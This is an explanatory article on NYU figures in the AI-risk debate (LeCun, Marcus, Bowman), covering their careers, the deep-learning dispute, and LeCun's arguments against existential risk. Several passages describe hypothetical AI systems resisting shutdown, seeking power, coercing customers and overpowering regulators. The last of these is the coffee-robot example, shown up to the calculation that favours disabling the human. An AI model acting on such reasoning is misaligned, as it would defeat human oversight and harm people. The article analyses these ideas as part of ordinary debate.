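# Skeptics of AI Risk and Alignment Researchers at New York University

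## The people, their posts and the years they overlapped

New York University (NYU) has employed people who disagree about how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who also led AI research at Facebook (now Meta), rejects the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. Gary Marcus, a cognitive psychologist and now a professor emeritus, has argued for decades that the methods behind today's AI are weaker than their makers claim, but he wants governments to regulate AI because he expects unreliable systems to do harm. Sam Bowman, who studies how computers process language, thinks current systems are impressive and their successors could be catastrophic. In 2022 he founded the NYU Alignment Research Group to work on that danger.

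Whether these people influenced one another depends in the first place on when each of them was actually at the university.

### Three careers

LeCun became a professor at NYU in 2003, after a career spent mostly at AT&T's research laboratories. He was already known for convolutional neural networks, programs that learn to recognize images by passing the same small filters over every part of a picture. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In December 2013 he joined Facebook to set up its AI laboratory, but he kept his NYU post. Meta's *Yann LeCun* profile lists him as a part-time Silver Professor (a named chair at NYU), and the International Academy of Digital Arts and Sciences' *Yann LeCun* page dates the part-time arrangement from January 2014.

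He held both jobs for almost twelve years. In late 2025 he left Meta to build Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), a Paris company, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). He stayed at NYU, where he still teaches and supervises graduate researchers, according to Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong*. NYU's *CILVR Seminar* announcement, for a talk scheduled for September 9, 2026, lists him as Jacob T. Schwartz Professor, affiliated with the Courant Institute, which houses mathematics, computer science and data science. It is unclear whether he returned to full-time work at the university after leaving Meta.

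Marcus earned his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with a study of why children say "goed" and "breaked". The Org's *Gary Marcus*, an unofficial career profile, dates the start of his NYU professorship to September 1997. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he argued that neural networks alone cannot explain thought, and that a mind must also manipulate symbols by applying general rules to variables, much as algebra does. That argument led to his later doubts about large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or word piece.

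Gary Marcus was still a regular professor of psychology and neural science when he co-founded the machine-learning company Geometric Intelligence, as Edge's *Gary Marcus* biography shows. Uber bought the company in December 2016, and he directed Uber's AI laboratory until March 2017. The exact date he became emeritus is hard to establish, but Smith (2020), in *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI*, already called him Professor Emeritus on January 7, 2020. He had therefore left the regular faculty at least two years before the alignment group existed.

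Bowman finished his doctorate at Stanford in 2016 and went straight to the NYU faculty, as his former supervisor says in an interview with him (Potts 2023, *Podcast episode*). He first became known for his work on benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare systems. One benchmark, which he built at Stanford, uses about 500,000 pairs of sentences to test whether a program can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. He began a research leave in the summer of 2022, according to an older version of his university page. He spent it at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He mentioned being on sabbatical at Anthropic in *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns*, the NYU-hosted post that announced the alignment group ("NLP" is natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human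 language). He has not returned to NYU and now describes himself as on long-term leave.

Five other members of the faculty come into the story:

- Kyunghyun Cho, a professor of computer science and data science, helped to invent the attention mechanism on which modern language models depend.
- Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who studies common-sense reasoning, wrote *Rebooting AI* (2019) with Marcus.
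- David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, moderated a 2017 debate between LeCun and Marcus.
- He He, an assistant professor of computer science and data science, studies how to evaluate and oversee language models.
- Mengye Ren, an assistant professor in the same two fields, works on machine learning.

| Person | NYU post | Field | Years | Standing and outside work |
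|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Professor | Psychology and neural science | September 1997 to some point before January 2020 | Regular faculty; co-founded Geometric Intelligence, then directed Uber's AI laboratory (December 2016 to March 2017) |
| Marcus | Professor emeritus | Psychology and neural science | By January 2020 to the present | Emeritus |
| LeCun | Professor | Computer science | 2003 to 2013 | Regular faculty; first director of the Center for Data Science from 2011 |
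| LeCun | Silver Professor | Computer science, data science, neural science, electrical and computer engineering | January 2014 to 2023 | Part-time; Facebook/Meta |
| LeCun | Jacob T. Schwartz Professor | The same four fields | 2023 to the present | Meta until late 2025, then AMI Labs |
| Bowman | Assistant professor | Linguistics and data science | From 2016 | Regular faculty until his leave began in summer 2022 |
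| Bowman | Associate professor | Linguistics, data science and computer science | By February 2023 to the present | On leave; Anthropic |
| He He | Assistant professor | Computer science and data science | In post in July 2026 | Regular faculty |
| Ren | Assistant professor | Computer science and data science | In post in July 2026 | Regular faculty |

The three men were on the active faculty together only from 2016 until January 2020 at the latest, and LeCun was part-time throughout. They also worked in different places. Marcus was a psychologist, while LeCun and Bowman both had ties to the Center for Data Science and to CILVR, a laboratory for machine learning, vision and robotics. By the time Bowman announced the alignment group, Marcus was emeritus, LeCun worked mainly at Meta, and Bowman himself was working for Anthropic.

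### Who leads the alignment group now

Bowman and NYU give different accounts of whether he still leads the group. Bowman writes on his own page that he led it "during 2022-24". His biography at a research nonprofit, Foresight Institute's *Samuel Bowman*, also refers to his work at NYU in the past tense ("When I was active at NYU"). But on July 30, 2026, NYU (2026) announced that Microsoft had chosen the group for a new alliance of universities working on AI safety and security, and the announcement used the present tense in naming Bowman, He He and Ren as the group's leaders.

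Bowman probably knows better than the university how he spends his time. On an earlier version of his page, he called himself a co-PI of the group (a co-principal investigator, one of the professors who share responsibility for a laboratory). The current version gives an end date instead, which looks like a deliberate correction. The university may have worked from an old list. The group also has little formal existence. In his founding post, Bowman described university labs as "mostly just labels for clusters of people within existing departments", and about a dozen researchers signed on to this one. A founder can gradually leave such a group without anybody recording a handover. Most likely, He He and Ren run it today and Bowman's name remains because he founded it, though NYU has not said so.

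By either account, Bowman was on leave from NYU throughout his time as leader. He wrote during those years that he was still advising research at NYU but taking no new students, and that he spent most of his time running a research group at Anthropic.

### Commercial interests

LeCun worked for Meta from 2013 to 2025 and now chairs AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 on the premise that the rest of the industry is using the wrong method. Marcus founded two companies, Geometric Intelligence and the robotics firm Robust.AI, and sells books about the failings of AI, most recently *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024). Bowman works for Anthropic, which sells access to LLMs and presents itself as concerned with safety.

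LeCun also chairs the technical research board of Logical Intelligence, another AI company, according to its *Yann LeCun* page. Meta did not invest in AMI Labs but expected to become a partner, The Decoder reported in *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs*. The alignment group received part of its early funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the research on AI risk. It also received an unrestricted gift of $25,000 through the Microsoft alliance.

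Each man therefore profits, in money or reputation, if people believe what he says. That is a reason to check their claims, but it explains their opinions less than it seems to, because the opinions mostly came before the interests. Marcus published his case against pure neural networks about thirteen years before he had a company. Bowman was at NYU, with no post at Anthropic, when he warned his colleagues in October 2021 against playing down what language models can do. He was still an assistant professor when he explained to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, why he cared about "AI Existential Safety". LeCun's case is mixed. For years he criticized LLMs while his employer, Meta, was spending heavily to build them, which didn't help Meta. But his dismissal of catastrophic risk suited the company, which stood to bear the cost of any strict regulation.

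### The basic terms

The people in this dispute often use the same words for different things. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary widely. In his founding post, Bowman set a narrower threshold, "human-like behavior on most aspects of language use, reasoning, and planning", and explicitly excluded robotics and movement. He thought AI that met this threshold would already be enormously consequential. LeCun's standard for human-level AI includes understanding the physical world. A system could therefore meet Bowman's threshold but not LeCun's, and both men could claim to have been right.

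The term "world model" causes similar trouble. It means a system's internal representation of how its surroundings behave, which the system can use to predict the results of an action. LeCun is building AMI Labs around the idea, and wants machines to learn such a model from cameras, robots and other sensors as well as from text. Bowman counted "world modeling" among the things the best LLMs of 2022 could already do well enough for many ordinary uses of language.

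Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. It does not guarantee that those intentions are good, and Bowman listed governing the operators of powerful AI as a separate problem. Scalable oversight, a branch of alignment research, is the study of how to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot easily check. The experiments that the NYU group planned included sandwiching, in which people try to get dependable answers from an unreliable model on a task that they cannot do unaided but that the model has the knowledge to do.

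An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps. Much of the worry about agents concerns instrumental subgoals, such as staying switched on or gaining resources, which are useful for almost any goal. Bowman gave the example of a system whose only goal is to make a product as profitable as possible. If it were capable enough, it would make more profit by coercing customers to buy and overpowering regulators who might stop it, even if nobody had programmed it to want power. LeCun and Bowman disagree about whether real systems would behave this way.

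Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. People in the field sometimes ask one another for their "p(doom)", the probability they assign to AI causing extinction or a comparable disaster. The figure is a personal judgment, and there is no agreed way to calculate it.

### Two kinds of skepticism

A person can be skeptical about AI in two ways. Capability skepticism is doubt that current methods, especially LLMs, will reach human-level intelligence. Risk skepticism is doubt that AI could cause catastrophe or human extinction. A person can have either doubt without the other, so there are four possible positions.

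| | Doubts that AI could cause catastrophe | Expects serious harm from AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Doubts that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence** | LeCun | Marcus |
| **Thinks that current methods may get there** | None of the three | Bowman |

LeCun's place is the easiest to document. He called LLMs a dead end at a conference in July 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. A few weeks earlier, he had told an audience in Paris that improving language models might be one path to more intelligent machines, but "kind of a slow way". That autumn he gave an interview to Fortune, published as Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reports from the interview that he does not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

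Marcus agrees with LeCun that larger LLMs will not be enough. In 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, he wrote that more data improves such models only up to a point and that they still do not fully understand the concepts they handle. But in March 2023 he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to the training of the most powerful systems. His main reason was the harm that mediocre and unreliable AI could do once companies had deployed it everywhere. The right-hand column of the table covers both this concern and predictions of extinction.

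Bowman takes both the technology and its danger seriously, although he is more tentative than his place in the table might suggest. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) complained that researchers in his field played down its successes, which he argued left society less able to prepare for the "potentially enormous impacts" of later advances. In the founding post, he thought it plausible that another decade or so of similar progress would bring human-like language, reasoning and planning. He called the downside "potentially catastrophic", acknowledged that the details were debatable, and expected that the same work could produce some of the most valuable tools ever invented.

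The fourth position is that current methods will succeed and that there is little to fear if they do. The view is fairly common among investors and some executives, but none of these three people holds it.

The word "skeptic", used alone, blurs the distinctions in this table. It groups LeCun with Marcus, although they want different things from governments. It also wrongly suggests that anyone who thinks poorly of LLMs must think them safe. As Marcus's position shows, a weak system can do a great deal of damage if a hospital or an army relies on it. LeCun hopes that AMI Labs will develop machines that can plan and reason, "perhaps all the way to human intelligence", so he does expect the kind of AI that worries Bowman, only by another route and probably later. His doubts about LLMs therefore cannot explain his calm about such machines, which requires a separate argument about how people will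 design and control them. Rapid progress in LLMs counts against LeCun's and Marcus's claims about capability, but it does not by itself show that LeCun is wrong about the danger.

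## The Marcus-LeCun dispute over what deep learning can do

LeCun and Marcus both doubt that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence, yet they have quarreled in public about deep learning since 2018. Deep learning means training neural networks that have many layers of simple connected units. An algorithm gradually adjusts the strength of the connections until the network gives the right output for most of the training examples. Both men think the method is useful, but they disagree about how much a machine needs built into it before it starts to learn. They disagree more bitterly about which of them first saw what the method lacked.

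### The debate of October 5, 2017

The dispute began politely when the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness brought Marcus and LeCun together at the law school, with Chalmers as moderator, to debate the question *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?* The center's announcement linked the question to an old argument in psychology between nativists, who hold that the brain has a great deal of inborn machinery for particular tasks, and empiricists, who hold that it relies mainly on general mechanisms for learning. Marcus was to argue for something like the nativist side and LeCun for the empiricist one.

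Marcus writes in *Some things @GaryMarcus might say* that earlier that day he had sent LeCun a list of points on which he thought they agreed, and that LeCun quickly accepted it. Marcus opened the debate with the list. A lecture that LeCun gave seven weeks later suggests that they agreed on much. *The Power and Limits of Deep Learning and AI*, Vodrahalli's (2017) notes on the lecture, records LeCun as saying that existing machine learning methods were incomplete. Reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards by trial and error, needed far too many trials to work in the real world, where a mistake can be fatal. He said machines would have to learn models of the world by observing it. They also needed common sense, which he described as the ability to fill in the blanks. Marcus complained of many of the same gaps.

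They disagreed about the remedy. Marcus proposed ten things that an AI system might need from the start, and later set them out in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018). Some came from his own *The Algebraic Mind*, such as operations over variables and the distinction between a type (dogs) and an instance (this dog). Others came from the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's work on infants: objects, places, paths and individuals that persist over time. The list also included causality and a capacity to weigh costs against benefits. Marcus later regretted leaving out time. When Chalmers pressed him on the list, LeCun replied that none of the ten needed to be innate.

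That account comes from LeCun's opponent, but LeCun defended much the same position four months later at Stanford, in a discussion with Christopher Manning, who studies language and AI. Abigail See, who moderated the discussion, reports in *Deep Learning, Structure and Innate Priors* (2018) that Manning called built-in structure a "necessary good" and LeCun called it a "necessary evil". LeCun argued that every built-in structure rests on an assumption that is wrong for some of the data. His own convolutional networks are built on the assumption that an object stays the same wherever it appears in a picture. He thought they might be obsolete in ten years, because a machine that learned well enough by observation would discover such regularities for itself, as he believed the brain does.

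Marcus compared LeCun's view to John Locke's picture of the mind as white paper. The comparison overstates LeCun's view a little, since he accepted that present-day networks need some built-in structure to learn at all. He wanted as little as possible, and he expected the amount to shrink.

### Why AlphaZero did not start from nothing

The best evidence for LeCun's side in 2017 came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Its AlphaGo Zero program learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without records of human games, and became stronger than every earlier version. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. DeepMind described the learning as "starting *tabula rasa*", or from a blank slate.

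Marcus tested that description with a simple formula:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate ways of representing information, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. A true blank slate would set *r* and *k* to zero and *a* to almost nothing, and would learn everything else from experience.

DeepMind's programs fail this test on several counts. The programmers built in Monte Carlo tree search, which follows possible moves and replies several steps ahead and keeps statistics on how they turn out. They also built in the rules, the layout of the board, and convolutional layers, which let the programs recognize a pattern of stones anywhere on the board. The Go program also exploited the fact that a Go board looks the same after a rotation or reflection. DeepMind left this out for chess, where it would have done harm, and Marcus presumed that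 people had made that choice from their own knowledge of the games.

He then compared these programs with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which received only the pixels on the screen, the score and the possible joystick moves. It had no rules and no tree search, so it was much closer to a blank slate. Marcus suspected that DeepMind had tried this system on Go, failed, and never reported it. He inferred that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to the extra structure. He offered no evidence for the suspicion, but the inference is plausible without it.

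The paper shows convincingly that AlphaZero was not a blank slate, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that AI needs the ten items on Marcus's list. The tree search and rules of Go built into AlphaZero are not on the list, and Marcus thought that people probably learn to search ahead in games. He also admitted that nobody had looked systematically for the built-in knowledge that would help across many kinds of task. His most effective point against LeCun was that LeCun had written, in the 1989 work that made him famous, that a network generalizes better as the amount of built-in knowledge goes up.

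### "A Critical Appraisal" and the reply

On January 2, 2018, Marcus published *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, the paper that ended his friendship with LeCun. It listed ten problems with deep learning, including its need for huge amounts of data, its opacity and its inability to tell causes from correlations. He thought many of these problems arose because neural networks can interpolate, giving correct answers for cases that lie among their training examples, but extrapolate badly to cases outside them.

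Marcus's clearest illustration was an experiment he ran in 1997. He trained small networks to output whatever number they received, with numbers written in binary, and he trained them only on even numbers. They handled new even numbers well but failed on odd ones, outputting 14 (1110 in binary), for example, when given 15 (1111). Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the training examples never required a 1 in the last digit. A person who sees a few examples grasps the rule "repeat the input" and applies it to anything.

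Those networks were tiny, and Marcus needed newer evidence that the problem persisted. He cited work by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who had added a distracting sentence to the passages in a reading test and found that the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. He also cited a test by the company Vicarious in which a program that played the Atari game Breakout failed after small changes, such as a shift in the paddle's height. He counted Bowman's sentence-pair benchmark among "important steps" in work on inference from text, but wrote that no deep learning system could draw open-ended conclusions from real-world knowledge at anything like a human level.

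Marcus wanted to keep deep learning, but in hybrid systems that combined neural networks with the symbol manipulation he had defended in *The Algebraic Mind*. In *The Case Against Deep-Learning Hype* (2018), MIT Technology Review was "tempted to agree" that deep learning was no silver bullet. Researchers were harsher, as Synced's *Gary Marcus’ Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018) recorded. Thomas Dietterich, a senior figure in machine learning, objected that deep networks learn internal representations as well as links between inputs and outputs, and that they translated languages better than any symbolic system had. LeCun wrote, "Tom is exactly right". He suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, which uses examples that people have labeled, and said the number of valuable recommendations Marcus had made was "exactly zero". By Marcus's account,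 LeCun also called the paper "mostly wrong".

LeCun's point about labels has held up well. Much of Marcus's evidence came from systems trained on labeled examples, and LLMs later learned a great deal from unlabeled text. But Marcus had considered learning without labels. He discussed LeCun's proposal to train networks to predict the next frame of a video, and called it useful but doubted that it would solve the problems on his list.

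By November 2018 the two were arguing again on Twitter, in exchanges collected by The Next Web (2018). LeCun granted that something was missing, since deep learning existed and AGI did not. He claimed only that deep learning, which he defined broadly as "gradient-based learning of non-linear functions", would be part of the solution. Marcus had made nearly the same claim in January. Marcus also promised to eat his "proverbial hat" if anyone showed him a deep network that could "invent math and astronomy".

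### Whether LeCun came round

In 2019 Marcus began to argue that language models such as OpenAI's GPT-2 lacked any stable model of the world. Marcus writes in *The False Glorification of Yann LeCun* that LeCun dismissed this as a "rearguard action". Three years later LeCun was making similar criticisms himself, telling the technology site ZDNet that current methods were "necessary but not sufficient". *Most of today's AI will never lead to true human intelligence* (Lokmat Times, 2022) repeated his remarks.

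Marcus replied immediately and angrily in *How New are Yann LeCun’s “New” Ideas?* (2022), pairing LeCun's statements with earlier ones of his own. LeCun had told ZDNet that the field had built a ladder and wanted to go to the moon, an image Marcus had used in The New Yorker in 2012. LeCun had also said in the interview that Marcus was "not an AI person" and had never written a peer-reviewed paper on AI. Marcus listed subjects on which he had published such papers, several with LeCun's NYU colleague Ernest Davis, and said ZDNet had posted a correction.

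That November, Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientific work, and withdrew it after three days of controversy. ChatGPT appeared at the end of the month. LeCun then posted a series of criticisms of LLMs. Marcus wrote that he would "not disagree with a single word" of them and joked that he was ready to make peace.

Marcus later gave the episode a less friendly explanation. In the essay on LeCun's "glorification", published in November 2025 as LeCun was leaving Meta, he claimed that LeCun fully changed his mind only after Galactica had failed and ChatGPT "ate his lunch". That timing is doubtful, because Marcus's own article about the ZDNet interview, written before either release, quotes an essay in which LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning argued that a system trained on language alone would never approach human intelligence. LeCun later praised Galactica as "amazing work",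 but he could have admired the tool while doubting that it would lead to AGI.

The larger accusation is that LeCun took ideas from others, including Marcus, without credit. On LinkedIn, LeCun asked Marcus "what idea" he meant, and Marcus replied at length in an *Open letter responding to Yann LeCun*. The record supports LeCun on world models, at least. According to notes on his November 2017 lecture, he was already calling for machines that learn a model of the world and use it to plan, almost two years before Marcus criticized GPT-2. Marcus also acknowledges that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had worked on the idea since 1990, so neither man can claim to have originated it. Marcus has a better case on LLMs, because he criticized them publicly first and LeCun resisted that criticism. His complaint about missing citations is also hard to dismiss, although the people counting them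 have mostly been LeCun's critics.

By January 2026 Marcus was, in his words, "basically on LeCun's side" in the dispute with Meta. In *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, he wrote that neither Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, nor Alexandr Wang, whom Zuckerberg had put in charge of AI, knew more about AI than LeCun did. Marcus thought Wang had no business telling LeCun what to think, but he still called LeCun "not a savory character". In a Financial Times interview that month, reprinted as *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, LeCun traced his ideas to a debate between the linguist Noam Chomsky and the psychologist Jean Piaget, which he had read about as a student. He had decided that Chomsky was wrong because "we learn everything".

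### LeCun's case against language models, and his alternative

LeCun has called LLMs an "off-ramp" on the highway to human-level AI, meaning that they are useful products but that making them larger leads away from the goal. At Brown University in April 2026, he said more bluntly that "AI sucks", according to the university's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He said that systems that handle language well fool people into thinking they are smart. He thinks that text describes only a small part of what an animal knows about the world, and that an LLM has no separate process for predicting an action's results before taking it.

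LeCun's alternative dates from his 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which begins with the question of how machines could learn as efficiently as humans and animals. The design has six modules. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, each is meant to be differentiable, so that a training algorithm can calculate how a small change in any part would affect the result. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts future states. A cost module scores how bad each state is for the system, and an actor searches for good sequences of actions. The other two modules are a short-term memory and a "configurator" that sets up the rest for each task.

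The world model is the difficult part. LeCun's early attempts tried to predict the next frames of a video, pixel by pixel, and ran into the problem that many futures are possible. As he explained in the 2017 lecture, a network that must commit to one picture while several outcomes are likely will produce a blurred average of them. His solution is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which doesn't predict pixels at all. Online notes on the paper, also titled *A path towards autonomous machine intelligence* (2022), describe the first steps, and the rest of the training follows from them:

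1. The system receives two related pieces of data, x and y, such as the start of a video clip and its continuation.
2. One encoder turns x into a representation, s_x, a list of numbers that summarizes it. Another encoder turns y into s_y.
3. A predictor uses s_x to estimate s_y. An extra variable can stand for whatever x leaves open, such as which way a car will turn.
4. Training compares the estimate with the real s_y and adjusts the encoders and the predictor to reduce the difference.
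5. A further condition forces the representations to keep information about x and y. Otherwise the encoders could give the same numbers for every input, and the prediction would be perfect but useless.

Because the model compares representations, its encoders can leave out unpredictable details, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree, and keep what matters for the outcome.

The system then plans by searching. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the resulting states, and the cost module adds up how bad they are. The system changes the sequence to lower the total and acts once it finds a good one. Engineers have long planned in a similar way with equations they wrote by hand, and LeCun mentioned NASA as an example in 2017. He wants the machine to learn the equivalent of those equations. For long tasks, he proposes a stack of JEPAs whose upper levels predict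 further ahead in less detail.

This is the research program behind AMI Labs. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), LeCun describes possible uses for such models outside robotics. He says a system with a model that predicts how a chemical compound behaves could search for changes that would give the compound a desired property. He sees similar uses in treating patients and controlling industrial processes.

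### The compounding-error argument

In talks since 2023 LeCun has also offered a short calculation to show that LLMs have a flaw that training cannot remove. An LLM writes an answer one word piece at a time, and each new piece depends on those before it. Suppose that every piece has the same probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, that these errors are independent, and that the model can never recover from one. The probability that an answer of n pieces is correct is then

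P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With e = 0.01, an answer of 100 pieces is correct about 37% of the time and an answer of 1,000 pieces about 0.004% of the time. To get 1,000-piece answers right half the time, the model would need an error rate of about 0.07% per piece.

The arithmetic is correct, but the assumptions describe LLMs poorly. Errors are not independent, because a model that understands a problem tends to get most of the steps right, while one that has misread it tends to go wrong repeatedly. If the errors behind a 1% error rate all fall in a tenth of the answers, the other nine-tenths contain none. The error rate also varies from piece to piece, since many pieces are easy or have several acceptable alternatives, and the risk lies mainly in a few decisions.

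The assumption that errors are permanent matters even more. Suppose that each new piece puts a correct answer on the wrong track with probability e, and brings a wrong one back with probability c. Over a long answer, the chance of being on the right track at any moment settles at

c / (c + e)

With e = 0.01 and c = 0.1, that is about 91%, and it does not fall as the answer gets longer. If c is zero, LeCun's result holds again. The argument therefore depends on whether models can notice and repair their own mistakes. Outside checks also help. A method that succeeds 37% of the time will succeed at least once in five independent attempts about 90% of the time, which is useful if a program can test which attempt worked. Such tests are often possible for computer code and formal mathematics but usually not for legal advice or medical diagnosis, where LeCun's worry is more justified.

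### Predictions and results

In 2022 Marcus published an essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He later said in an interview (Hoffmann, in *‘Not on the Best Path’*) that it was about why scaling, the use of ever more data and computing power, would not lead to AGI. He also pointed out in 2022 that Minerva, a Google model that scored well on a hard school mathematics exam, still struggled to multiply four-digit numbers. LeCun's forecasts from the same period are broadly similar, though he put more emphasis on planning and the physical world.

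The results of 2025 and 2026 are hard to reconcile with the claim that deep learning is hitting a wall. The research organization METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this length at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, both released in 2025. A correction in March cut recent values by up to 20%. By May, METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, the limit of what METR's tasks can measure reliably.

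These figures bear on LeCun's compounding-error argument. If the risk of a task-ruining error were constant throughout a task, a 60-minute horizon would imply a risk of about 1.2% per minute of human work, and a 320-minute horizon about 0.2%. Longer tasks still fail more often, as LeCun's formula implies, but the error rate, which he treats as a fixed weakness of the method, fell several-fold within a year.

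ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to LeCun's own concerns because it consists of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover by acting. People can solve all of them. The best frontier model scored about 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. On September 3, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The lower score is fairer for comparing models, and it is still a large improvement in six months on a test of exploration and planning. The foundation says it is not calling Astra AGI.

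The change is larger still in mathematics. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems run by the research group Epoch AI, was about 5% in July 2025. It reached 97.6% in September 2026, on a corrected and slightly smaller set, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). On October 6 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. Proving theorems in existing fields is probably not what Marcus meant by inventing mathematics, but AI is closer to doing that than it was in 2018.

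Neither man has changed his conclusion. In December 2025, Marcus called LLMs a "dress rehearsal" for AGI, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*. After Astra was released, he disputed that it was AGI, as the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (September 2026). LeCun said that month that LLMs were "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*.

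Both conclusions are compatible with these results. LeCun's standard includes understanding the physical world, and none of the three measures involves physical tasks. Marcus can argue that the best systems are no longer pure deep learning, since they run programs and use proof checkers, and he has always called for hybrids. That defense is only partly convincing, because a language model that calls on a calculator is a much looser combination than the built-in handling of variables he asked for in 2017. Both men's predictions of what LLM-based systems would be able to do have been too low, but whether such systems will reach human-level intelligence remains open.

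### Built-in symbols or learned representations

The 2017 disagreement has narrowed but not ended. In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* (2022), Browning and LeCun wrote that everyone in deep learning now accepts that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols. They saw the open question as whether engineers must build in that ability or a network can learn it. They favored learning, partly because training works by small, continuous adjustments, which a hand-written module of strict rules does not allow. All reasoning would have to pass through such a module, and the rest of the system could not improve it. They also noted that critics had announced the limits of neural networks several times since the 1960s and had been wrong each time.

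In *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, Marcus called this a "walk-back". In 2015 LeCun, Hinton and Bengio had written that operations on large vectors (long lists of numbers) should replace the rule-based manipulation of symbols. Marcus also rejected the choice Browning and LeCun offered. He argued that a system that learns to use symbols is still a hybrid, and that he had never said learning them was impossible. He thought it unlikely, because infants seem to pick up abstract rules from very few examples and because the networks of the time still failed to learn multiplication reliably from enormous amounts of data. He added that deep learning's past success does not guarantee that it will overcome the next obstacle.

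The evidence about infants has not changed, but the argument from multiplication is weaker than it was in 2022, given what models can now do in mathematics. High scores do not show how the models do it, however. A network might have learned something that works like algebra, or it might have learned a very large number of overlapping special cases and rely on outside programs for the rest.

LeCun's own design also has more innate structure than his rhetoric suggests. Its six modules are built in, and training cannot change the hard-wired part of the cost module. Marcus asked why someone who accepts that much innate structure should reject innate symbols. The implicit answer in LeCun's work is that the modules determine how the system learns and what its goals are, while the content of its knowledge comes from experience.

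Marcus wrote in January 2026 that a world model needs explicit, structured knowledge of time, space, causes, people and objects, in a form that a program can look up and reason with. He praised LeCun for trying something new, but he sees LeCun's JEPA as only "another opaque, uninterpretable neural network" and expects it to leave many of the faults of LLMs unfixed.

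## LeCun's case against existential risk and the 2023 Munk Debate

LeCun told a press event in Paris in June 2023 that there was "no question" machines would become smarter than people, though he thought this was many years away, according to Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. At the same event, he called the idea that AI gravely threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous".

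He gave most of his reasons in an interview with The Hub (2023), a Canadian news site, shortly before he took part in the Munk Debate that month:

- Intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. People have that wish because they evolved as a social species with a hierarchy, and engineers will build machines "to be subservient to us".
- Human-level AI will come gradually, from a design that nobody has invented yet. It "is not going to just emerge".
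- Safety is "just another engineering problem". Engineers will build it into AI as they built it into jet engines.
- If bad actors get powerful AI, the good people, who are more numerous and better funded, "will have more powerful AI".

Elsewhere, LeCun has also questioned the motives behind talk of extinction, claiming that it helps a few large firms obtain rules that suit them and keep out competitors, which economists call regulatory capture.

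### The wish to dominate and the coffee robot

LeCun draws his evidence about domination mostly from animals. He argues that baboons and chimpanzees live in hierarchies and compete for rank, while orangutans have no desire to dominate anybody. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the case in a 2019 Scientific American article, "Don't Fear the Terminator". When LeCun posted it on Facebook, a long argument followed in the comments, which a reader copied to an online forum under the title *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

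The first objection, from the commenter Elliot Olds, concerned instrumental subgoals. He wrote that an AI whose goal is to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down and try to gain power, because both would help it make money. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, then reduced the objection to a toy problem in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human nearby may switch the robot off before it finishes, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

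Let *p* be the chance that the human switches the robot off first, and let the coffee be worth 1. The robot's expected rewards are:

leave the human alone: 1 − p

press the button: 1

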